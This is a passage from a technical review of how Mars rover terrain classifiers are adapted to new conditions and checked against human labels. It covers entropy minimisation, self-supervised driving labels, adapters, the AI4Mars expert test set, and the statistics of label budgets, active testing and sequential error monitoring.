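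Test-time entropy minimisation adapts the network while it is in use and needs no source images. The software classifies a batch of new images, computes the average entropy of the predictions, which is lower the more certain they are, and adjusts a small set of weights to reduce it, often the ones that rescale features inside the network. With two labels, let z be the raw score for soil minus the raw score for sand, and p the resulting probability of soil. The entropy H then changes with z at the rate

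dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

Lowering the entropy therefore pushes z away from zero, making the more likely label even more probable. Because the network applies the same weights to every pixel, a common label can also replace a rare one. Suppose a batch has nine soil pixels with z = 1 and one sand pixel with z = −0.5, all labelled correctly, and the software can only add the same number to every score. Adding 0.6 lowers the average entropy from 0.59 to 0.48, but it also moves the sand pixel to z = 0.1, so the network labels it soil. Accuracy falls from 100% to 90%, and recall for sand falls from 100% to zero.

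In each of these examples, the quantity the team can monitor without labels improves while the classifier fails or gets worse. A test on labelled target images would reveal the failure.

### Preparing for conditions that training left out

A team can also try to build a classifier that copes with new conditions from the start. *OT-Drive* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a network for off-road driving that marks each pixel as traversable or not. The network is trained without images from the new conditions, so this is generalisation rather than adaptation. Its inputs are a colour image and a map of the direction each part of the surface faces.

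The network first estimates the weather, the time of day and the type of road, then multiplies the three sets of probabilities to get a weight for every combination. If it gives snow a probability of 0.9 and night 0.8, snow at night gets a weight of 0.72, even if the training data included snow by day and dirt roads at night but never snow at night. For every combination, a language model trained to match text with images supplies reference features for traversable and non-traversable ground. The weighted average of these features is called the scene anchor.

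The network then matches pixel features to the anchor by optimal transport, which maps one distribution onto another while keeping the total difference between matched features as small as possible. The share of pixels matched to each reference is fixed in advance from the network's initial label predictions, so poor initial predictions can distort the result.

The team tested the network on two public off-road collections, ORFD and ORAD-3D. They held out scenes whose combination of weather, time and road type never appeared in training. For ORFD, they trained on 8,300 images from 21 scenes and tested on about 1,400 images from three familiar scenes and 700 from two unseen ones. For ORAD-3D, they trained on 40,000 images from 102 scenes and tested on 26 scenes, four of them unseen. They also trained on ORFD alone and tested on ORAD-3D. The table gives the overlap score (IoU), averaged over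 the two labels.

| Method | ORFD, familiar | ORFD, unseen | ORAD-3D, unseen | Trained on ORFD, tested on unseen ORAD-3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFF-Net (image and surface direction) | 92.3% | 68.4% | 85.8% | 72.9% |
| M2F2-Net (image and surface direction) | 91.3% | 69.0% | 86.7% | 75.8% |
| ROD (image only) | 93.7% | 88.8% | 69.4% | 75.7% |
| OT-Drive | 95.4% | 95.2% | 89.9% | 89.8% |

OT-Drive scored almost as well in the unseen scenes as in familiar ones, and it did nearly as well on ORAD-3D when trained only on ORFD as when trained on ORAD-3D itself. Most of the gain came from the scene anchor. Adding the anchor to a plain version of the network raised the score on unseen ORFD scenes from 73.1% to 94.1%, and then adding optimal transport raised it by less than 0.1 points.

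The tests used only two and four unseen scenes, so the choice of scenes matters a great deal. ROD came second on unseen ORFD scenes and last on unseen ORAD-3D scenes. Zhao and colleagues observe that the networks using surface direction did well at night but struggled on snow, while the image-only network did the reverse. A different pair of test scenes could therefore have changed the ranking.

"Unseen" here means a new combination of familiar conditions. The paper acknowledges that the network can only recombine weather, times and road types from a fixed list. Nothing on that list corresponds to an unfamiliar Martian sand. The method used no labels from the new conditions, but scoring it required pixel labels for the unseen scenes, which the two collections supply.

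### Labels from the vehicle's own driving

A vehicle can produce its own training labels by driving, without a person labeling any pixels. Its camera photographs a patch of ground ahead, and the software records where the patch is. When the vehicle reaches the patch, its sensors measure how the ground behaves under it. That measurement becomes the label for the earlier image, and a network learns to predict it from the ground's appearance. The labels are specific to that vehicle.

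The measurement can be slip. A system called WayFASTER, for example, uses the achieved speed divided by the commanded speed, so a robot that is told to drive at 1 m/s and manages 0.6 m/s gives the ground a traction of 0.6. It can also be vibration. Jia, Li and How (2025), in *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability*, take the vertical acceleration a_z over a tenth of a second, compute its root mean square, and divide by the speed v:

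bumpiness = sigmoid( RMS(a_z) / v )

The sigmoid function maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Dividing by speed matters because the same ground shakes a faster vehicle harder. Readings of 2 m/s² at 1 m/s and 1 m/s² at 0.5 m/s both give a bumpiness of 0.88.

The simplest way to label terrain is to count ground the robot has crossed as traversable. In *I Move Therefore I Learn* (de Miguel, Beltrán and colleagues, 2025), a person drives the robot by remote control while the software builds a map of colour and height. The software then cuts out 1.6 m squares along the robot's path, and a network compresses each square into 32 numbers and groups similar squares into clusters. The network was trained on general photographs of textures, so it needs no training images from the site. To judge new ground, the software compresses a square in the same way and measures its distance to the nearest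 cluster. The shorter the distance, the more traversable it rates the ground.

The team scored the resulting maps with F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

A map with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.78, and one with these values swapped scores 0.55. This weighting suits a robot because driving onto bad ground is worse than avoiding good ground. The table shows tests on a university campus, where two other systems classified the same areas. NAEX judges terrain by its shape, and WVN learns from camera images and the robot's motion.

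| Ground the robot had driven on | NAEX | WVN | de Miguel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paved path | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Paved path and grass | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Pavement beside a road | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Pavement and pedestrian crossing | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

People labelled the ground types on these maps by hand, so the evaluation used human labels from the target environment although the method used none. The team counted a ground type as traversable only if the robot had already driven on it. In the first row, the other two systems lost points for accepting grass that the robot crossed without trouble later in the same test. The scores therefore measure how well a map reflects the robot's past experience, and only indirectly how well it separates safe from unsafe ground.

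Tests in four simulated landscapes, with exact labels from the simulator, show the drawback of this caution. The method did best in a forest, scoring 0.48 against 0.27 for the better of the other two methods. It trailed slightly in a park and beside a lake. On a hill, both other methods scored above 0.94, but this one scored 0.20 because the robot had kept to the path and the method rejected the slopes on either side. After a simulated drive over parts of those slopes, its score rose to 0.76.

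Jia and colleagues measured success by whether a robot reached its goal, which requires no labelled images. Their system, TRAIL, combines learned bumpiness with the shape of the ground, which it estimates from a camera and a laser scanner. Instead of using a grid of cells, it stores both as an implicit representation, a function that the planner can query at any point. The planner first finds a route that avoids steep slopes and high steps, then bends the route and slows the robot to reduce shaking.

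Jia and colleagues compared TRAIL with WayFASTER and with a system that uses only the terrain's shape. In simulation, they also tested SALON, a 2025 system that learns from a small store of its own driving experience. SALON's developers had released the part that judges terrain but not the planner, so the team wrote its own planner.

| System | Simulated forest, goals reached in 24 runs | Field trials, goals reached in 15 runs |
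|---|---|---|
| TRAIL | 23 | 13 |
| Shape only | 15 | 4 |
| WayFASTER | 9 | 1 |
| SALON, with a substitute planner | 4 | Not tested |

SALON reached the goal in all three runs on simulated grassland, where it correctly gave a rock a high cost. In the forest, it sometimes missed trees in dark areas and rocks hidden under leaves, both of which looked different from anything in its stored experience. The substitute planner may also account for part of its low score, so the result is weak evidence about the complete system.

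Each field trial covered only about 9 m. Jia and colleagues trained the networks on data from one wheeled robot and drove another in the trials. They saw no noticeable harm to TRAIL from this change, but they had no network trained on the second robot's own data for comparison, because errors in that robot's position estimates had made its data unusable for labelling.

On a longer route of about 370 m, people had to intervene eight times, five of them after the wheels lost traction on wet ground. TRAIL had learned from vibration, and wet ground can be smooth but slippery. Labels from driving therefore cover only the kind of trouble that the chosen sensor measures. The team blames the tyres, but also suggests collecting training data in wet conditions.

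### The ground that never gets a label

*SAM-VTP* (Hoefs, Xie and colleagues, 2026) notes that driving produces labels that capture effects such as slip and sinkage, which neither shape nor ground type can express, but only for ground the robot has already driven over. A sensible driver avoids the worst ground, so the training data contains few or no examples of it.

Jia and colleagues trained WayFASTER and the other systems on about 27 minutes of driving through grassland and forest, during which the robot encountered small rocks and bushes but avoided trees and other large obstacles. In one simulated forest test, WayFASTER treated a fallen log as traversable and failed all three runs. In another test, it did the same with a tree. Its training data included no collisions with such objects, so nothing in the data indicated that they would stop the robot.

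TRAIL avoided most of these obstacles without having hit any in training, because a laser scanner can measure a log's height. The shape of soft sand may not show that it is hazardous, and a rover would have to drive onto some to learn about it from experience.

Suppose 1,000 patches of sand look the same in images and 50 of them would trap the rover. The operators avoid 45 of the traps using other clues, such as the way the sand has drifted. Five traps remain among the 955 patches open to driving, a rate of about 0.5%, compared with 5% among all 1,000. A network trained on the drives would underestimate the danger about tenfold wherever those other clues are missing. In practice it would have even less data on traps, because the rover may not get out of the first one.

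A team can collect mild examples of bad ground, for instance by letting the wheels slip a little at the edge of a sand patch and then backing out. The network must then extrapolate from slight slip to ground that would trap the rover. De Miguel and colleagues' method needs no examples of bad ground, since it accepts only ground that resembles what the robot has already crossed. It would still accept a trap whose colour and height match those of a safe path.

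Hoefs and colleagues compute labels from ground type and shape, so they don't need to drive over the terrain. They wrote a table that gives paved surfaces a value of 1.00, firm natural ground 0.80, loose debris 0.55 and blocked areas 0. Software lowers the value on steep or rough ground. For slopes between 12 and 35 degrees, it multiplies the value by a factor that falls steadily from 1 to 0.3, so smooth loose debris on a slope of 23.5 degrees gets 0.55 × 0.65, or about 0.36. This method labels every pixel, including those on ground too dangerous to drive over. But the values in the table are one team's judgement of how well a typical wheeled vehicle would drive on each surface.

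The network reached an overlap score of 0.886 on simulated scenes kept out of training, compared with 0.854 for an earlier system. The reference labels came from the same table and formulas as the training labels, so the score measures agreement with that labelling method. No one labelled the target images independently.

### Small updates trained on human labels

People can label dangerous ground without driving on it, at least where the danger is visible. Retraining the network on these labels is straightforward, but sending a complete new network to another planet uses scarce bandwidth. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to adapt a network by changing only a small part of it.

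Olivi, Santero Mormile and Tartaglione (2025), in *Efficient Adaptation of Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation in Space Applications*, tested adapters, small modules that correct the output of a network's existing layers. If a layer computes f(x), the adapted version computes

f(x) + A(f(x))

where A is the adapter. Training changes the adapter's weights and leaves the original layer alone. Because A rescales features and mixes them without any further non-linear step, software can afterwards merge it into the layer, and the adapted network runs about as fast as the original.

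The team began with a network trained to distinguish rock, terrain and sky in 9,766 computer-generated images of the Moon. They adapted it separately to 36 real photographs of the Moon, about 18,100 AI4Mars images, and 835 Mars images from the MarsData-V2 collection. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is recall averaged over the three classes, so random guessing scores about 33%.

| Training on the target images | Weights trained on target labels | Moon photographs | AI4Mars | MarsData-V2 |
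|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 57.6% |
| New network from scratch | 14.3 million | 85.4% | 87.9% | 87.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 14.3 million | 92.7% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| All adapters | 1.6 million | 89.7% | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| Most important adapters only | 0.13 million | 89.5% | 80.3% | 90.6% |

Without target labels, the network did no better than chance on AI4Mars. Adapters recovered nearly all the benefit of full fine-tuning with about a tenth of the weights. Keeping only the most important ones cut the update for MarsData-V2 to 0.8 MB, compared with 55 MB for a full network. Dropping the rest lowered scores by about one point on MarsData-V2 but almost ten on AI4Mars.

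Some of the improvement on AI4Mars probably came from learning how the dataset was labeled rather than what Mars looks like. AI4Mars has no sky label, so the team counted everything in its mask for ground more than 30 m away as sky, and they describe the resulting labels as often imprecise. A network that correctly labeled distant ground "terrain" would be marked wrong until it learned this convention from the target labels. The score of 34.1% therefore understates how well the network classified the images at first, so the later gain overstates how much it improved.

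All of these scores rely on labels from the target environment, both to adapt the network and to test it. Only the Moon experiment resembles a new mission with few labels, and its test set held at most about a dozen photographs. In a preliminary check on the Moon photographs, a network with adapters lost accuracy faster than the original when the team added random noise or blur. The experiment does not show whether adapters help identify soft ground, because the team merged soil, bedrock and sand into a single "terrain" class.

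### Sending new abilities to a rover

*MANTLE* (Durai and Doran, 2026) proposes storing DINOv2, a large general-purpose image network, on the rover and never changing it. DINOv2 turns images into features and has no Mars-specific training. For each new task, people on Earth would train a small output network, called a head, and send only that to the rover. The shared network takes up about 85 MB, while the head that outlines boulders takes up 2.9 MB. Purohit and colleagues compared training methods and found that networks did best on Mars data when the pretrained part stayed fixed, which supports this design.

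To train the boulder head, Durai and Doran collected 27,122 colour images from Curiosity's first 2,302 Martian days, about six and a half years. A vision-language model selected the images that contained boulders. SAM 2, a general model for outlining objects, then traced the boulders, and people corrected the outlines. This produced 6,232 labelled images. The team split them by day, so that no day supplied both training and validation images.

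Durai and Doran tested the head on 53 images from day 2305 onwards, which showed parts of the route that the rover had not reached during the training period. The overlap score was 0.735, compared with 0.753 on the validation images. The score was at least 0.70 on 33 of the 53 images. The head did worst on images of small rocks and pebbles, which Durai and Doran consider a negligible risk to a rover.

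The drop is far smaller than the one Wagstaff and colleagues found when they tested a network on later images from the same rover. The two results aren't directly comparable, because outlining boulders is a much narrower task than sorting images into 24 categories, and the boulder head had labels from a far longer period. A mission in its first weeks would not have labels from such a long period at its own site.

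Durai and Doran prepared the test labels in the same way as the training labels, with SAM 2 drawing outlines and people correcting them. This saves a great deal of work, but a person who reviews a plausible outline may accept small errors that they wouldn't have made themselves. If SAM 2 tends to miss the same kind of half-buried rocks in both sets, and the reviewers overlook them too, the head can learn this mistake without lowering its test score. The selection step also excluded from the test set any image in which the vision-language model failed to notice a boulder. Specialists could measure both effects by labelling a random sample of later images from scratch.

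A head can only use distinctions that the fixed network's features contain. If firm soil and soft sand produced the same features, a new head couldn't separate them, however much data people on Earth labelled, and the team would have to replace the 85 MB network. Durai and Doran don't test this in their experiments, because their surface head distinguishes only boulders from everything else. They also have yet to test the full sequence of compressing a head, sending it and running it on hardware like a rover's.

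## What a human-labelled check measures and how many labels it takes

After adapting a classifier, a rover team still has to check whether it works in the new environment. The most direct way is to compare its output with an expert test set, a collection of images that specialists have labelled and that the team keeps out of training. The resulting score covers only the pixels that the specialists labelled, and any mistakes in their labels make it less accurate. It is also far less precise than one might expect from the number of pixels.

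### How volunteers and experts labelled AI4Mars

Volunteers labelled the AI4Mars training images on a website, after a short tutorial that Swan and colleagues designed for children as young as nine or ten. A white marker on each Curiosity image showed how wide 50 cm was. Software darkened everything more than 30 m from the camera, and volunteers were instructed to ignore the darkened areas. Most images went to about ten volunteers, who outlined patches of soil, sand, bedrock and big rock and could leave the rest blank.

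A program checked for careless work by measuring how well each volunteer's outlines overlapped with the others' outlines for the same image. The team prioritised the lowest-scoring 20% when reviewing labels by hand, and discarded the worst. Another program then merged the remaining labels pixel by pixel. It kept the most common label only if at least three volunteers had chosen it and they made up more than 65% of those who had labelled the pixel. For example, six votes for soil, one for sand and one for bedrock give soil 75%, so the pixel is labelled soil. If soil gets three votes, sand two and bedrock one, soil has only 50% and the pixel stays blank.

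About ten rover drivers and mission scientists labelled the expert test set. Its 323 Curiosity images came from seven orbital terrain types, and the team assigned three experts to each type (Vincent and colleagues, who used the set later, count 322 images). The experts worked alone but had met beforehand to agree on how to label, which made their labels more consistent but less independent. The team removed poor images, most of them taken near dusk, so the test set contains little of the low light that can confuse a classifier.

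Expert labels are much harder to get than volunteer labels. By 2022, Swan and colleagues had enlarged the collection from about 326,000 volunteer labels to about 425,000 and added images from Perseverance. The collection still had about 1,500 expert labels, counting each expert's work on each image separately.

### What the 96.67% covers

The classifier trained on merged labels reached 96.67% accuracy on the Curiosity test set. Each column of the table shows how the classifier labelled the pixels of one true terrain type.

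| Classifier's label | True soil | True bedrock | True sand | True big rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil | 99.10% | 3.64% | 0.88% | 6.76% |
| Bedrock | 0.32% | 94.90% | 5.62% | 0% |
| Sand | 0.57% | 0.37% | 93.45% | 0% |
| Big rock | 0.01% | 1.09% | 0.05% | 93.24% |

The errors that matter most to a rover are big rock labelled as soil (6.76% of big rock) and sand labelled as bedrock (5.62% of sand), because in both cases the map shows potentially hazardous ground as easy.

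Swan and colleagues made three versions of the test set, which require labels from at least one, two or three experts for each pixel. In every version, all the experts who labelled a pixel must agree. The 96.67% comes from the strictest version, in which one blank or one dissenting label removes the pixel from the test. Blanks were common because the experts skipped any ground they were unsure about. In some images they labelled only a small part of the terrain.

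The pixels that pass this filter are the ones people find easy, and most are probably easy for a classifier too. Suppose 40% of the nearby ground passes and the classifier is right about 80% of the rest. Its accuracy over all the nearby ground is then 86.7%. But the 80% is an assumption, because the test doesn't measure accuracy on the unlabelled ground. If 40% passes, the test result is compatible with any overall accuracy from 38.7% to 98.7%.

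The test images also come from the same rover and crater as the training images, and the team chose them to represent the variety in the training set. The score therefore measures performance in the source environment.

### What the expert labels revealed about SPOC

The AI4Mars team also used expert labels to compare two versions of SPOC, JPL's terrain classifier. According to Zooniverse, the older version, trained on about 1,000 labelled images, agreed with the experts on 40.85% of pixels. The newer version, trained on more than 100,000 volunteer labels, agreed on 91.41%.

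Some of this gap comes from how the versions were compared. The older version used different categories, which the team had to translate into the new ones, and it had no equivalent of big rock. Big rock makes up only about 3% of the data, so its absence probably explains about three of the 50 points. The translation could explain more. If an old category had included both sand and loose soil, the team would have had to translate all of it as one or the other, turning some predictions that were correct under the old scheme into errors.

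The result was still a useful warning, because NASA had already used a SPOC classifier in Curiosity's ground operations, though not necessarily this version. Anyone who translated the older version's maps into soil, sand and bedrock in the same way would have been wrong about more than half of the ground.

Twenty labels can reveal a failure of this size. A classifier with 40.85% accuracy gets about eight of 20 independent checks right. If its accuracy were 80%, it would score that low about once in 10,000 tries. Specialists could label 20 well-chosen points in an afternoon, but showing that a classifier is good takes many more labels.

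### How many independent checks a claim needs

If a classifier is wrong with probability p, it gets through n independent checks without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the p for which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n checks find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. The limit is about 5% after 60 checks without an error, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000.

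The points checked have to match the claim being tested. For example, showing that recall for big rock is at least 95% takes 59 error-free checks on points that really are big rock. With big rock covering 3% of the ground, specialists would have to label about 2,000 random points to find that many.

Requiring a perfect result also rejects many good classifiers. The team can allow a few errors if it labels more points, and the table shows how many points it needs for each number of allowed errors. Each row gives the same 95% assurance that the classifier misses no more than 5% of big rock.

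| Errors allowed | Big-rock points needed | Chance that a classifier missing 2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |

The team has to choose a row of the table before it starts. If it begins with 59 points, finds an error and then moves down the table until the classifier passes, a bad classifier has several chances to pass by luck, and the assurance is weaker than 95%.

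### Why a million pixels are not a million checks

A navigation image from Curiosity has about a million pixels, but labelling them all provides fewer than a million independent checks because errors on neighbouring pixels are correlated. If the classifier mistakes a sheet of bedrock for soil, it gets thousands of pixels wrong for the same reason.

A simple remedy is to calculate one accuracy for each image and treat the images as the independent units. If accuracy varies between images with a standard deviation s, the 95% margin for k images is

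1.96 × s / √k

The Perseverance test set has 49 images. With an assumed spread of 20 points between images, the margin is 1.96 × 20 / 7, or about 5.6 points either way. If each image held 100,000 labelled pixels, treating all 4.9 million pixels as independent would give a margin of about 0.04 points for a classifier with 80% accuracy.

Even a margin of 5.6 points may be too small, because the 49 images come from only four Martian days. If average accuracy varied between days by 10 points, a margin based on four days would be about 16 points.

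More images therefore help much more than more pixels. Under the same assumption of 20 points, the margin is about 2.2 points for 323 images, and bringing it down to 2 points takes about 385. Labelling costs less if specialists mark a few random points in each image instead of outlining everything. A standard formula for the number of independent checks that m points in each of k images are worth is

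k·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between errors in the same image. With ρ at 0.1, 1,000 points are worth about 92 independent checks if they come from ten images, and about 526 if they come from 100. The true ρ for a terrain classifier could be higher or lower, and a team would have to estimate it from its own labels.

### Labelling more where hazards are likely

Random points are an inefficient way to study rare hazards, because most of them land on ordinary ground. In stratified sampling, the team first divides the ground into groups, called strata, using information it already has, such as the classifier's confidence or the height of the surface in stereo images. Specialists then label random points in each stratum. The overall error rate is

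Σ_h W_h × (error rate in stratum h)

where W_h is the stratum's share of the ground. The team can label one stratum heavily without distorting the estimate, because the weights restore the true proportions.

Suppose stereo images show something raised on 5% of the ground at a site. The classifier has missed a big rock at 10% of the points in those raised areas and at 0.1% of points elsewhere, so missed rock covers about 0.6% of the ground overall. With 1,000 labels placed at random, only about 50 fall in the raised areas, and the standard error of the estimate is 0.24 percentage points. Splitting the 1,000 labels evenly between the raised areas and the rest of the ground reduces the standard error to 0.15 points. Random placement would need about 2,600 labels to match that.

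The saving in labels is larger when the goal is a small typical error in the estimate than when it is a guaranteed upper limit. Specialists would expect to find an average of 0.5 missed rocks among the 500 points on level ground. If they find none, the upper limit on the rate of missed rocks in that stratum is still 3/500, or 0.6%. Skipping the level ground altogether to save labels would be a mistake, because soft sand is often level too.

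### Choosing each label in turn

Active testing also concentrates labels where errors are likely, but it selects the images to label one at a time. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) describes the method for a pool of N unlabelled images and a budget of M labels.

1. A second model, the surrogate, estimates for each image how likely the classifier is to be wrong.
2. A program draws an image at random, with a probability q proportional to that estimate.
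3. A specialist labels the image.
4. The program records whether the classifier was wrong and multiplies the result by a weight.
5. The team retrains the surrogate with the new label if it can afford to, and the program draws again.

Without the weights, the estimated error rate would be too high, because the program seeks out difficult images. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that the plain average is biased. The weight for the m-th label is

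v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × ( 1/((N − m + 1)·q) − 1 )

If every remaining image has the same chance of being picked, q equals 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. With 1,000 images and 100 labels, the first image picked gets a weight of 0.28 if its chance was five times the average, and 1.9 if its chance was half the average. The estimate is the average of the weighted results, and its average over many repetitions is correct even if the surrogate is poor.

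The surrogate's quality determines how far a single estimate is likely to be from the truth. Kossen and colleagues found that active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision on two simpler collections of everyday images, and about half as many on a collection with 100 categories. But when they trained a standard network on only 250 images and used it as its own surrogate, active testing did worse than random sampling. They suggest that the network judged its own uncertainty poorly.

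A classifier in a new environment may well have this problem. If it is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar crust and the surrogate learned from the same source images, the program will seldom choose images of the crust for labelling. Any it does choose are weighted heavily, so an image with a tenth of the average chance of being chosen counts about nine times. Most estimates of the classifier's error would then be too low and a few much too high. In one test, Kossen and colleagues found that a random forest, a quite different kind of model, was a better surrogate for a neural network than other neural networks were, probably because it made different mistakes.

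### Correcting a model's labels with a few human ones

Another way to save labels is to let a second model label everything, and have people label a small random sample to find out how far off it is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the mathematics. Let Y be 1 where the terrain classifier is wrong and 0 where it is right, and let f be the second model's prediction of Y. With N unlabelled points and n labelled ones, the estimated error rate is

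(average of f over the N points) − (average of f − Y over the n points)

and the 95% margin is

1.96 × √( var(f − Y)/n + var(f)/N )

For example, the second model might flag 8% of 100,000 points as classifier errors. Specialists check 400 other points and find errors on 10% of them, but the second model flagged only 7%. It missed the specialists' error rate by 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 11%. If the specialists and the second model disagreed on 5% of the 400 points, the margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for the 400 human labels alone. Reaching 2.2 without the second model would take about 730 human labels.

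Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on seven real problems and, for six of them, counted the human labels needed to reach a conclusion. Two of those six involved classifying images. Showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human labels with the method and 449 without it. Showing that the Amazon had lost forest took 21 with the method and 35 without it. The Amazon problem resembles a rover's because the trusted labels came largely from people who had visited the ground, while the predictions came from satellite images. In all seven problems, the interval based on the model's predictions alone missed the true value.

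*PPI++* (2023) points out that the second model's predictions, if inaccurate, can make the interval wider than human labels alone would. It corrects this by multiplying f by a weight λ chosen from the data, where a λ of zero ignores the second model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) adds that for any fixed λ the estimate is right on average even if the second model is biased.

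The basic method assumes that the labelled points are a random sample of the same ground as the unlabelled points. A correction measured in an Earth test yard would therefore not be valid on Mars, where the second model may make different mistakes.

A team can also correct a model's labels while actively choosing which points to label itself. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) draw the points whose outcome the second model is least able to predict. They ran 1,000 trials with up to 500 labels each on two image collections, one with 100 categories and one with 200. The combination usually had the smallest error, although on the larger collection it did no better than random sampling with one setting. Standard active testing did worse than random sampling on both collections, probably because its surrogate poorly predicted where the classifier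 would fail. Kossen and colleagues had found a saving of about half on one of these collections with a different classifier and surrogate, so a team can't count on a particular saving before it tries the method.

### Watching the error rate as labels arrive

Labels from a moving rover arrive in small batches, and the team will want to look at the results after each one. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at each look, but the chance that it misses at least once over repeated looks is much higher.

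Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use confidence intervals that stay valid however many times the team checks the results. The team calculates an upper limit on the source error rate from labelled source images and chooses a tolerable increase, such as five percentage points. After each new target label, a program updates a lower limit on the target error rate and raises an alarm if that limit exceeds the source upper limit plus the tolerable increase. If the error rate has not risen by more than the tolerable increase, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a level the team sets in advance.

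In a simplified version, the score starts at 1, doubles whenever a specialist finds an error, and is multiplied by 8/9 whenever the classifier is right. If the true error rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. It then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long the team watches, so 20 is a suitable alarm level.

The check needs fewer labels to detect a larger increase in error. If the classifier is wrong 59% of the time, as the older SPOC was in the expert comparison, the alarm comes after about nine labels on average. If the error rate has only doubled, to 20%, it takes about 75. Podkopaev and Ramdas found the same pattern in simulations.

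Their method also raises no alarm for harmless changes. In one experiment, they distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways. Shifting the digits sideways or up and down looked the least serious to a person, but only this distortion consistently lowered the network's accuracy. A test for any change in the images would have raised alarms for the harmless distortions too.

However, the method assumes the classifier is sound until the labels show otherwise, which is the wrong assumption in a new place. Ten labels without an alarm is very weak evidence that the classifier works there. A team that wants proof before it trusts the classifier should wait until the upper limit on the error rate falls below the highest rate it can accept. The same kind of interval supports both uses. Neighbouring images are a problem here too, because the guarantee depends on independent labels.

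### When the human labels are wrong

All these calculations treat the experts' labels as the truth, but Swan and colleagues found signs that the labels for bedrock and big rock are less reliable than those for soil and sand. A larger share of the pixels marked as bedrock or big rock had that label from only one or two of the three experts. Some of the missing labels may be blanks rather than disagreements, but Swan and colleagues suspect some ambiguity in the definitions or in how the experts drew the outlines. The definition of big rock depends partly on size, so an expert has to judge from a flat image whether a rock is more than 30 cm high.

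Labelling errors limit what a test can show. With two types of ground, a true accuracy a and a labelling error rate e, the measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

if the classifier and the specialists make their mistakes independently. With e at 5%, a perfect classifier scores 95% and one that is right 98% of the time scores 93.2%. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the measured accuracy is too high instead, and a classifier can score 100% while being wrong.

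Asking more experts helps remove accidental errors, but not errors the experts share. If three experts each mislabel 5% of points by accident, independently of one another, all three will mislabel the same point about once in 8,000 points. But if a thin crust over loose sand looks like bedrock, all three will probably call it bedrock, because they are looking at the same photograph and none of them has touched the ground.

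Rover drivers know how earlier drives went on similar-looking ground, which is a good reason to prefer their labels to a volunteer's. That experience is less useful in a new place, where similar-looking ground may behave differently. Swan and colleagues say that slip and driving energy correlate strongly with terrain type, but there are still exceptions, and these can be serious, as when Spirit became trapped.

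If 2% of the ground that every specialist would call soil is too weak to carry the rover, a human-labelled check will still count the label "soil" as correct on that weak ground. Increasing the number of labels from 300 to 30,000 would narrow the margin of error on the classifier's agreement with specialists, but it would not reveal the weak ground.

### What could replace or supplement human labels

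Wheel-slip measurements, unlike human labels, can test the claim that a rover following the classifier's map will seldom slip badly. If the rover drives 60 separate stretches and slip stays under the limit on all of them, the rate of bad stretches is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies to future drives only if the stretches are far enough apart to count as independent and the future drives cover similar ground, with routes chosen in the same way.

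This claim concerns only the ground that the map leads the rover to, so it doesn't need evidence from ground the rover avoided. But slip measurements provide little evidence about the classifier's recall for hazards, because the rover has stayed away from the hazards the classifier found. They also come too late to inform the first drive.

Labels made by other models take little effort to produce and are available before the rover moves. Used alone, they can make the classifier look better than it is, because the models may make the same mistakes. Suppose a task has two labels, and the terrain classifier and a second model are each wrong on 10% of points, including 8% where both are wrong. They then disagree on only 4% of points, so a team that treated the second model's labels as the truth would report an error rate of 4% instead of 10%.

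Two models are likely to make the same mistakes if they learned from the same photographs or the same volunteers. Reviewing a model's labels, as people did with Durai and Doran's boulder outlines, is less safe than having specialists label a random sample from scratch. The team can use such a sample to measure the second model's errors and correct for them with prediction-powered inference.

Specialists can also save time by judging groups of similar images instead of single ones. Panambur, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Learning to Guide Scientifically Relevant Categorization of Martian Terrain Images*, trained a network without labels to sort small patches of Curiosity's colour images into 150 clusters by texture. A geologist labelled sample patches from the clusters and looked at the ten most similar patches from other sites for each sample. On average, 83.6% of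 these belonged to the same category as the sample, but the share ranged from 10% for the worst category to 100% for 12 of the 25. The network also sometimes confused the rover's tracks with layered bedrock.

If a team copied the geologist's label to all ten neighbours, about 16% of the copies would be wrong. That is far too many for testing a classifier whose error rate may be 3%. The ten nearest patches are also the easiest to get right, so labels copied to a whole cluster would probably be wrong more often.

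Clusters are more useful for deciding what to label. A team could treat each one as a stratum and have specialists label a few random patches from it, so that no common kind of ground goes unchecked. A geologist who looks through the clusters may also notice a type of ground that the classifier has no label for. The team can't detect this from an accuracy score if the specialists have to choose from the classifier's list of labels.

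## What rovers and landers have shown in operation

Tests on labelled images measure a classifier under conditions that researchers chose. In operation, spacecraft have several times encountered ground or scenery that differed from what engineers expected, with consequences ranging from a few lost days to a lost mission. In most of these cases, the mistake came from people or hand-written rules, so the record is better evidence of which shifts occur in practice than of how a learned classifier handles them.

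### What steers a rover today

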